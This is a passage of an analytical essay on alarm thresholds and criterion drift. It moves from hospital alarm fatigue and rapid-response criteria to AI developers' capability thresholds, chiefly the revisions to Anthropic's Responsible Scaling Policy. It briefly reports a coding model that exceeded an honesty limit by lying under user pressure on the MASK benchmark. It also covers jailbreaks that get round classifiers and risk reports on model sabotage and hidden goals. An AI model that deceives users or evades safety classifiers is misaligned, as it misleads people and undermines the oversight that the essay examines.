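A larger study by Bonafide's team did adjust for such factors, and the link disappeared. The researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, though other factors did.

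| Circumstance | Response time (minutes) | Comparison | Response time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed action | 5.5 | No such alarm | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

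The difference between new and experienced nurses looks most like criterion drift, because it could come from hearing thousands of harmless alarms over several years. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms are harmless. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how quickly each group responds to alarms that matter, and 50 such alarms are too few for that.

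Most of the other differences seem sensible. A child who has already needed help once is more likely to need it again, and a parent in the room can call the nurse. CHOP also reported that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. If the nurses had just grown indifferent to the sound, they should have taken as long to answer those alarms as the rest. They must have been using other evidence, such as the type of alarm or what they knew about the child.

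Becker's Hospital Review reported a study in which nine nurses on a children's ward chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because something about the situation was reassuring. Relying on the nurses' judgement may well be better than relying on the monitor alone, but the hospital would have to watch the nurses at work to find out.

Newer studies are also inconclusive. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff acknowledged high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to a high-severity alarm by one second, while only about five extra slowed the response to a low-severity alarm by the same amount. Labelling the serious alarms seems to have kept responses to them fast even when there were more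 alarms. However, staff acknowledge an alarm by pressing a button, which does not prove that anyone helped the patient.

Staff report a stronger effect. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one intensive care nurse compared alarm fatigue to building up a tolerance, "where your threshold for alarms increases". The same nurse described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because somebody had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but recovered less well than staff had hoped. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

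In a survey of 70 German intensive care nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure alone caused alarm fatigue, nurses who worked more should feel it more. The survey was small and measured what nurses reported rather than how they responded to alarms.

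Nurses clearly act on far fewer alarms than their monitors raise. The evidence that their criterion keeps rising as harmless alarms accumulate is weaker, because the best study found no effect over two hours and nobody has followed the same nurses for years. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports that an effort to reduce alarm fatigue in two intensive care units did not speed up responses. In the adult unit, the mean response time rose from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds.

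### Rules about when to call for help

Hospitals have also tried to fix the response in advance. Under a rapid response system, ward staff have written criteria for when to call a team with intensive care skills, often known as a medical emergency team. For example, a nurse who sees a systolic blood pressure below 90 should call the team without first persuading a doctor that the patient is ill.

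The largest early test was the MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in 2005. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Over six months, the hospitals with a team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was similar, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with a team and 5.9 in the others.

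Staff in the MERIT trial often did not follow the criteria. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. The trial was therefore not a fair test of what happens when staff follow the criteria, but it shows that writing a threshold and providing a team may not be enough, at least in the first six months.

New South Wales went further in 2010 with Between the Flags, a programme for all its public hospitals named after the flags that mark safe swimming areas on Australian beaches. Staff plot each vital sign on a standard chart with coloured zones. A reading in the yellow zone should lead to a clinical review, and one in the red zone to an emergency call. The state sets the zones, so staff on a busy ward cannot quietly change them. According to *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards*, the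 criteria have not changed substantially for more than ten years.

Cardiac arrests became less common after the programme began, but Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that the rate had already been falling. The clearest new change was a drop of about a fifth in deaths among patients whose conditions are rarely fatal. The whole state adopted the programme, so there was no comparison group, and other improvements in care could explain some of the change. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that rapid response systems may greatly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests in hospital, but it rated the strength of that evidence as low.

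Printing alarm limits on a chart does not ensure that staff call for help when a reading crosses one. Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, checked the records of 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which used a similar chart with three levels of response. The patients' readings crossed a limit 3,440 times.

| Response the chart required | Times a reading crossed the limit | Staff had altered the limit, so no call was due | Staff called | A call was due but staff made none |
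|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 285 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Patient's own medical team | 825 | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Senior ward nurse | 2,330 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| All | 3,440 | 31% | 19% | 50% |

Staff gave the response specified on the chart for only about one in five threshold crossings. The chart required a call to the emergency team when oxygen saturation fell below 90%, but staff called in 12 of 65 cases. Some of the omitted calls may have been harmless. Patients averaged 17 crossings each, so many were probably repeat readings of a problem that staff already knew about, and a senior nurse may have looked at a patient without anyone recording it.

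Staff were most likely to skip the mildest warnings, which were also the most common. Flabouris and colleagues suspect that alarm fatigue is part of the reason, and worry that so many triggers and exceptions make the whole chart less effective. A hospital that adds a lower tier of warnings to catch problems early may therefore teach its staff that a reading past a limit is often unimportant.

The limits do not separate patients in danger from those who are safe very well. Relias Media's *Threshold Vital Sign Abnormalities as Triggers for Rapid Response Activation* summarises a study in which 70% of patients who had a serious event had crossed a limit, as had 30% of those who had no such event. By the method described earlier, this gives a d′ of about 1. Only 9.2% of the patients who crossed a limit had an event. Nurses made 120 calls while readings crossed a limit 4,739 times, so following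 the rule literally could have meant up to 40 times as many calls.

Nurses can supply some of the missing evidence. *Modifications to MET Call Criteria* (2024), a literature search by Monash Health Library, includes a Belgian study in which a scale of nurses' intuition flagged nine of the ten patients who soon had a serious event, while the NEWS score flagged three. The false-alarm rates were 7% for intuition and 3% for NEWS, which gives a d′ of about 2.7 and 1.4 respectively. Ten events are too few to be conclusive, but the result supports letting staff call whenever they are worried, as the Adelaide chart did. Staff must then call when a patient reaches a written limit, but they can call sooner.

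A randomised trial published by Rossetti and colleagues in 2025 tested another way of using nurses' concern. Their software monitored how nurses kept records for signs of worry, such as extra measurements or notes written at unusual times. Patients on units that received its warnings had about a 36% lower risk of dying in hospital than patients on the other units. The warnings were worth responding to because they gave staff better evidence.

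Simple thresholds can also help if the alert reaches someone who acts on it. In a Saudi trial of more than 60,000 ward patients, Arabi and colleagues introduced an electronic alert for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert appeared when a patient met two of three fixed conditions: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert.

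### Exceptions for individual patients

In most of these systems, doctors can change the calling criteria for an individual patient. Such a change resembles the waivers at NASA, except that it can apply to every later reading. A doctor may have good reason to make one, since some patients always have a slow pulse or low blood pressure, and others are dying and do not want intensive care.

Staff can also alter a patient's limits to stop the calls. In a study of one hospital's staff, *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, nurses dissatisfied with a doctor's response said they would call the team repeatedly. One nurse said they "keep calling it until they change it", and the calls eventually forced doctors to alter the criteria. Nurses complained that some patients then stayed at the altered levels for 48 hours without a proper review. In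 such cases the limit changes because of the number of calls, whether or not the patient is any safer.

How often doctors make exceptions varies by hospital and by which patients researchers count. In the studies that Monash Health Library found, the rate ranged from 1.7% of all admissions at one large hospital to 63% at another, where researchers counted only patients who had already needed a rapid response call.

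Most of these studies found that patients with altered criteria did worse. At the first of those hospitals, 0.9% of patients with altered criteria had a cardiac arrest, compared with 0.2% of all patients. In a Melbourne emergency department, patients with altered criteria were more likely to die or need intensive care within 72 hours, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. A survey of 430 patients at two other Melbourne hospitals found no link with harm, but only 26 of the patients had altered criteria, so the survey could easily have missed a link.

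These comparisons cannot show that the exceptions caused the harm. Doctors alter the criteria for older, sicker patients, who would be more likely to die under any rule. In Adelaide, alterations were more common among the patients who died, but 28 of those 29 patients had a do-not-resuscitate order. For some of them, calling the emergency team may have been the wrong response however bad their readings became.

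Chinthamuneedi, Phaltane and colleagues (2023), in *Modifications to rapid response team (medical emergency team) activation criteria*, draw a stronger conclusion than their data support. They followed 271 patients with altered criteria at a hospital in Toowoomba, Australia. Of those who crossed the altered limits, 93.3% had an adverse event, compared with 3.8% of those who did not. The researchers take this as strong evidence that altering the limits endangers patients. But anyone who crosses a loosened limit is already very ill, and the adverse events included delayed treatment on the ward, which a loosened limit makes more likely almost by definition. It would be better to compare patients whose limits were altered with similar patients who kept the standard limits.

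The same study found that patients with altered limits needed the emergency team as often as other patients. That might mean the altered limits prevented no calls, or that they reduced a high rate to an ordinary one. Until researchers randomly assign similar patients to standard or altered limits, hospitals have no firm evidence that altered limits are safe. Patients who receive them are at higher risk, which is a reason to set an expiry time for each alteration and re-examine the patient before renewing it.

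### An oxygen limit that was wrong for some patients

Some exceptions recur so often that they point to a fault in the rule. NEWS scored every patient's oxygen saturation on the same scale, which counted 96% or above as normal. The scale did not suit people with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose breathing does not clear enough carbon dioxide from the blood. Many of them have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. Too much oxygen can make their carbon dioxide rise further, so doctors usually aim for a saturation of 88–92%.

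In December 2017 the Royal College of Physicians published a revised score, NEWS2, with a second oxygen scale for these patients. The table shows the points for a patient receiving oxygen, which adds two points under either scale.

| Oxygen saturation | Original scale, with the two points for oxygen | Second scale, with the two points for oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 2 |
| 94% | 3 | 3 |
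| 97% | 2 | 5 |

Under the original scale, a patient at 90% was at the level the doctors wanted but scored enough for an urgent review, while a patient at 97% might have been receiving a dangerous amount of oxygen but scored only 2. The uniform threshold therefore caused both false alarms and misses in this group, and no single change to the limit could have corrected both.

In 2014, well before the revision, Eccles and colleagues proposed a version of NEWS for patients with chronically low oxygen. Intensive care staff make a similar distinction when they choose monitor limits. In the German survey by Balzer and colleagues, they typically wanted an urgent oxygen alarm at 88% for patients with COPD and at 90–92% for patients with other conditions.

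The second scale's value depends on what the score is for. Pimentel and colleagues (2019) applied both versions to the records of about 250,000 hospital admissions in England. NEWS2 was no better than NEWS at identifying which patients with confirmed hypercapnic failure would die, and it was worse among patients who were only at risk of hypercapnic failure. The result is plausible, although Pimentel's team included developers of the original score. A saturation of 88% may be normal for someone with severe lung disease and still indicate a higher risk of death than that of someone with healthy lungs.

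Echevarria and colleagues (2019) studied alerts and deaths among 2,645 patients who came to hospital when their COPD suddenly worsened. Using the second scale only for patients with hypercapnic failure removed the need for an urgent review in 3.1% of patients. Using it for everyone with COPD cut alerts by 12.6%, and few of the patients who no longer triggered an alert died. It also predicted deaths better than NEWS, correctly ranking a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived 72% of the time, compared with 65% for NEWS.

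The two studies reached different conclusions about how widely to use the second scale, perhaps because Pimentel's at-risk group included many people without confirmed COPD. Both used past records, so neither could show whether patients do better when staff use the new scale. The revision also made a new mistake possible, because someone now has to choose the scale. If staff use the second scale for a patient with pneumonia but otherwise healthy lungs, an oxygen saturation of 88% scores no points instead of the three it would score on the original scale.

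## Capability thresholds at AI developers

AI developers have no past catastrophes to check their alarms against, but they can find out whether anyone can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the company then does what it promised. Anthropic has the longest experience of this. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

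### Promises in if-then form

The original policy was a set of conditional promises. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it did not yet know what more advanced models would need.

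An if-then commitment guards against criterion drift by fixing in advance how a company will respond if a model reaches a capability threshold. But it works only if tests can show whether the model has the capability and the company can build the required safeguards.

Anthropic also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It recognised from the start that some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by governments, might be beyond any single company. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

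The promise to pause had an exception, which in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the promise was therefore always conditional, but that many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

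### Early revisions

Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024, after checking how well it had followed the original. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk.

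The new version removed or loosened several requirements that had caused trouble. It allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict abilities well enough to justify a particular figure. It no longer named tests in advance, and required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far from each threshold.

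That last change could make an alarm either easier or harder to trigger. Having to argue for safety, rather than wait for proof of danger, implies a low criterion. But whoever writes the argument now chooses the evidence, which a fixed list of tests would have limited. Anthropic's reason for the change was that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of the ASL-3 security requirements so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 for the first time the same month. Anthropic argued from its threat model that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, than through theft by one of a few employees. The timing looks convenient,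 and the wording of the revision does not show whether the argument or the approaching deadline came first.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model would not help novices with biological or chemical weapons. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, and by February 2026 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

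It called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer settle the matter. Slower experiments could provide better evidence, but by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment of this kind, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

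However, the people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would require more than 300 people in each group. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the models on sale when the paper came out.

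Anthropic acted in May 2025 despite the ambiguity, partly because ASL-3 turned out to be manageable. But the ambiguity weakened the policy's effect on others. A company can add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, but it will struggle to persuade a government to restrict the whole industry for that reason.

To decide whether a model can replace scarce experts in designing a new weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline makes the current biology thresholds harder to erode. If each model were compared with the previous year's models instead, each might seem to add only a little help, and the total could become large without any single model crossing the threshold.

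Activating safeguards does not guarantee that they keep working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report. During that time the protection was weaker than Anthropic believed, although nobody had moved the threshold or decided to respond less strongly.

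### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced most of the structure in February 2026. Version 3.0 no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The existing ASL-3 protections remained among Anthropic's own plans, while stronger security meant to stop governments from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry.

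Anthropic gave three reasons for not keeping the promise. Ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards planned for later models were too hard for one company to achieve. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that the highest of its security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

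Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if an important part of its argument is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

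That kind of argument has no fixed baseline, unlike the comparison with 2023 models. If five companies each accept any model that is only slightly riskier than their competitors' latest, all five could follow this rule while the total risk from the industry rose without limit. Requiring board approval makes the argument harder to use casually, but the board will face the same competitive pressure as the executives.

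The threshold for automating AI research also changed. The table shows it at three stages, with the responses Anthropic planned for its own models.

| Version | When a model or company crosses the threshold | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), first level | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Explain how it has reduced the risks from models with harmful goals |
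| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), second level | A model can dramatically speed up AI progress | Stronger safeguards, largely undefined |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue the research and security goals in its Roadmap |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation | Security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of models' behaviour and safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |

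Version 3.0 removed the first level just as it was becoming difficult to apply, two weeks after Anthropic hesitantly decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 therefore got a report much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required, though the removal still looks like moving a threshold to avoid crossing it.

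Anthropic's first Risk Report replaced it with an argument that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR, an outside evaluation group, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not find that the risk was high.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the research threshold again. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. If AI tools made research much faster but progress was slowing for other reasons, so that the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because it wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. It conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

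### A threshold met in advance

Doubling the rate of AI progress is a demanding standard because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, and Anthropic would have to achieve or expect about that much in one year to meet the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts. In the draft of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

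Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can hold because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. A new model's test scores reveal acceleration only after researchers have done the work, so acting on a forecast leaves time for a response, much like the buffers that Karnofsky recommended for tripwires.

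Outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

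METR's broader study did not settle the question either. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study estimated that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The range was 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well to both sides of the threshold. Cotra read the published version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential material.

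Much of that material remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore knows that the alarm went off but cannot judge how much evidence set it off.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, it must delay a model this capable in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic may not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

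Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced at the end of November that the company had postponed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (凤凰网, 2026), the delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei attributed it to a wish for better security and alignment rather than to any particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, called both periods too short.

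In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive describes these as voluntary steps towards laws that would bind every company. A company can respond to danger without a rule that forces it to, but a voluntary delay lacks the protection of a response fixed in advance.

### Thresholds stated as numbers

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument about whether a model has crossed it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set one using MASK, a benchmark that measures how often pressure from a user to lie leads a model to contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. Under xAI's risk framework, a model should give dishonest answers on MASK less than half the time.

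xAI nevertheless released a coding model that scored above the limit, and a later model came close to it. There may be a good case for treating a coding model differently, since programmers rarely press it to lie about its beliefs. If so, the framework should have included the exception before the score was known. An exception made afterwards is a waiver, whatever the reason for it, and a precise number does nothing to prevent one.

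A precise limit can also be misleading when a model is close to it. Suppose the limit is 50% dishonest answers and the test has 1,000 independent questions. A model with a true rate of 49% would score above the limit by chance about one time in four, and a model with a true rate of 51% would pass equally often. Unless the rule fixed the number of attempts, a company could repeat the test until it got the result it wanted. The score also does not show how much harm a model would do at 49%, or why 51% would be unacceptable.

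On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal, that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

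perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better one that gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Because better models have lower perplexity, an agreed limit would be a figure that no company's model could go below until its safeguards were ready.

The proposal responds to Anthropic's complaint about competition, because no company would fall behind by keeping to a limit that bound them all. Perplexity is also easy to measure, and if everyone measured it on the same text in the same way, there would be little to reinterpret. But it is only distantly related to any threat model. Predicting text well is not dangerous in itself, and two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do.

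Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Laws based on the computing power used in training have a similar weakness.

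### The argument over rigid commitments

Karnofsky, who had earlier proposed ways to choose tripwires, joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. He thinks a binding commitment is useful if its writers foresee the future well enough to choose the right action, but otherwise makes the right action harder to take. He came to believe that such poor foresight was more common than expected in a field that changes as fast as AI.

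Anthropic's old policy, for example, led the company to concentrate its security work on preventing theft of its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. By following the policy, staff may have worked on the wrong priorities.

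Karnofsky's other main objection is that the old policy made it harder to assess danger honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them and that safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He expected that people would find it easier to describe the danger as they saw it if the consequences were milder.

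The likelihood-ratio rule shows how strong such pressure could be. In the earlier worked example, the best threshold was 0.19 and the watcher missed 4% of dangerous cases. Suppose each alarm now forces a long pause, so that a false alarm costs the company 50 times as much. The company's best threshold rises to 2.15, and the watcher misses 56% of dangerous cases. The higher threshold might be right if the pause harmed everyone else equally, but it would be far too high for the public if most of the loss fell on the company's shareholders.

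The declaration of November 2026 fits Karnofsky's prediction, since Anthropic announced a crossing on the basis of a forecast once doing so no longer required a pause. But this is only one case, and the acceleration may by then have been too obvious to deny under any policy. The gain in honesty also had a drawback, because an alarm that is easy to raise may lead to little action.

There is some evidence that nonbinding goals can work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it had thought from the start that the goal was achievable. A binding promise would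 have mattered most for the harder safeguards that Anthropic moved to its recommendations for the industry.

Critics accuse AI companies of "moving the goalposts", a charge that appears in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices. Nobody can rely on a commitment that a company can rewrite shortly before it becomes hard to keep. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records these changes so that companies cannot make them unnoticed. Such a record can show when a rule changed and in which direction, but usually only the company can explain why.

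Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have let competitors overtake it. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last option because a commitment that a company will not honour gives false reassurance.

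Williams and Freund still had serious reservations. They thought that without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that publishing a report admitting this would cause much less alarm than a pause. Other companies might also weaken their own rules without becoming more open in return. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals nine months later went some way towards this.

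Karnofsky argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, rather than hard to change any policy for any reason. Almost everyone could agree with that, but the people who judge the reasons are usually the ones the policy was meant to restrain. Making any policy hard to change gives others time to object. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year before it happened, so even a voluntary policy was not easy to change.

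### Looking for habituation

None of the reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is criterion drift. Competition changes the consequences of raising an alarm, ambiguous tests make dangerous models harder to tell from safe ones, and an infeasible safeguard is a flaw in the planned response. To count as drift, the change would have to come from staff growing used to the danger.

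The public record contains little direct evidence of criterion drift. Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger, and in 2026 it declared a threshold met based on a forecast. Both decisions imply a low criterion. However, during a period without a catastrophe, Anthropic's policy has lost its fixed tests, its safety margin and its promise to pause. Growing used to the danger might make such changes easier to accept, but so might learning that the original rules were badly designed.

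One safety argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have severe hidden flaws in their goals. As with any period without alarms, this experience is strong evidence only if such flaws would probably have come to light in the earlier models. The argument would begin to resemble NASA's reliance on its "experience base" if Anthropic gave it more weight with each release without showing that the flaws would probably have been found.

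A company could test its staff for habituation by having them reassess the evidence behind past decisions, such as the one in May 2025, with names and dates removed and recent cases mixed in. If they no longer saw a need for safeguards where the same evidence had once led the company to add them, their criterion would have risen.

That result alone would not establish the cause, because commercial pressure could have the same effect. New employees face much the same pressure as veterans but have seen fewer uneventful releases, so a higher criterion among veterans would suggest habituation. But veterans, like experienced nurses, may also know more about which warning signs are harmless. The test should therefore include planted cases that the organisers know to be dangerous, to see whether veterans miss more of them or only raise fewer false alarms.

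Outsiders would need to see the evidence. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to that of its employees. These evaluators could choose the old cases, hide the outcomes from the judges and publish how far the judgements had moved, without releasing the confidential material.

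## What a fixed threshold costs when the original model was wrong

Fixing a threshold in advance protects it from drift, but also preserves any mistake in the model used to set it. Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments was largely that such mistakes are common in a fast-changing field. Whether they matter more than drift depends on how large each is, which the earlier worked example can help estimate.

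### Drift compared with a wrong estimate

In that example, a miss causes 500 times the loss of a false alarm. The best threshold, 0.19, gives an average loss per case of 0.60 times the loss from a false alarm. If nobody fixes the threshold and the criterion drifts up to 1.5, hits fall from 96% to 69% of dangerous cases and the average loss rises to 1.61. False alarms also fall, from 42% of safe cases to 7%, so the people on watch may well think things have improved.

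Now suppose the analyst overstated the harm of a miss, which is really only 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The fixed threshold then produces an average loss of 0.44 per case, nearly all of it from false alarms, while the drifted criterion produces 0.22. The best threshold would have been 1.34, and drift has by luck brought the watchers close to it.

| True cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cost per case, threshold fixed at 0.19 | Cost per case, criterion drifted to 1.5 | Cost per case, best threshold |
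|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 2.18 | 15.49 | 0.90 |

Let *q* be the chance that the analyst exaggerated the stakes in this way. Fixing the threshold saves 1.61 − 0.60 = 1.01 per case if the estimate was right, and wastes 0.44 − 0.22 = 0.22 if it was not. Fixing is cheaper on average when:

(1 − *q*) × 1.01 > *q* × 0.22

This is true as long as *q* is below about 82%, so an organisation would have to be fairly sure that its model was wrong before drift became the better choice. The break-even point depends on how far the criterion would drift. It is 64% if the criterion moved only to 1.0, and 97% if it moved to 2.5.

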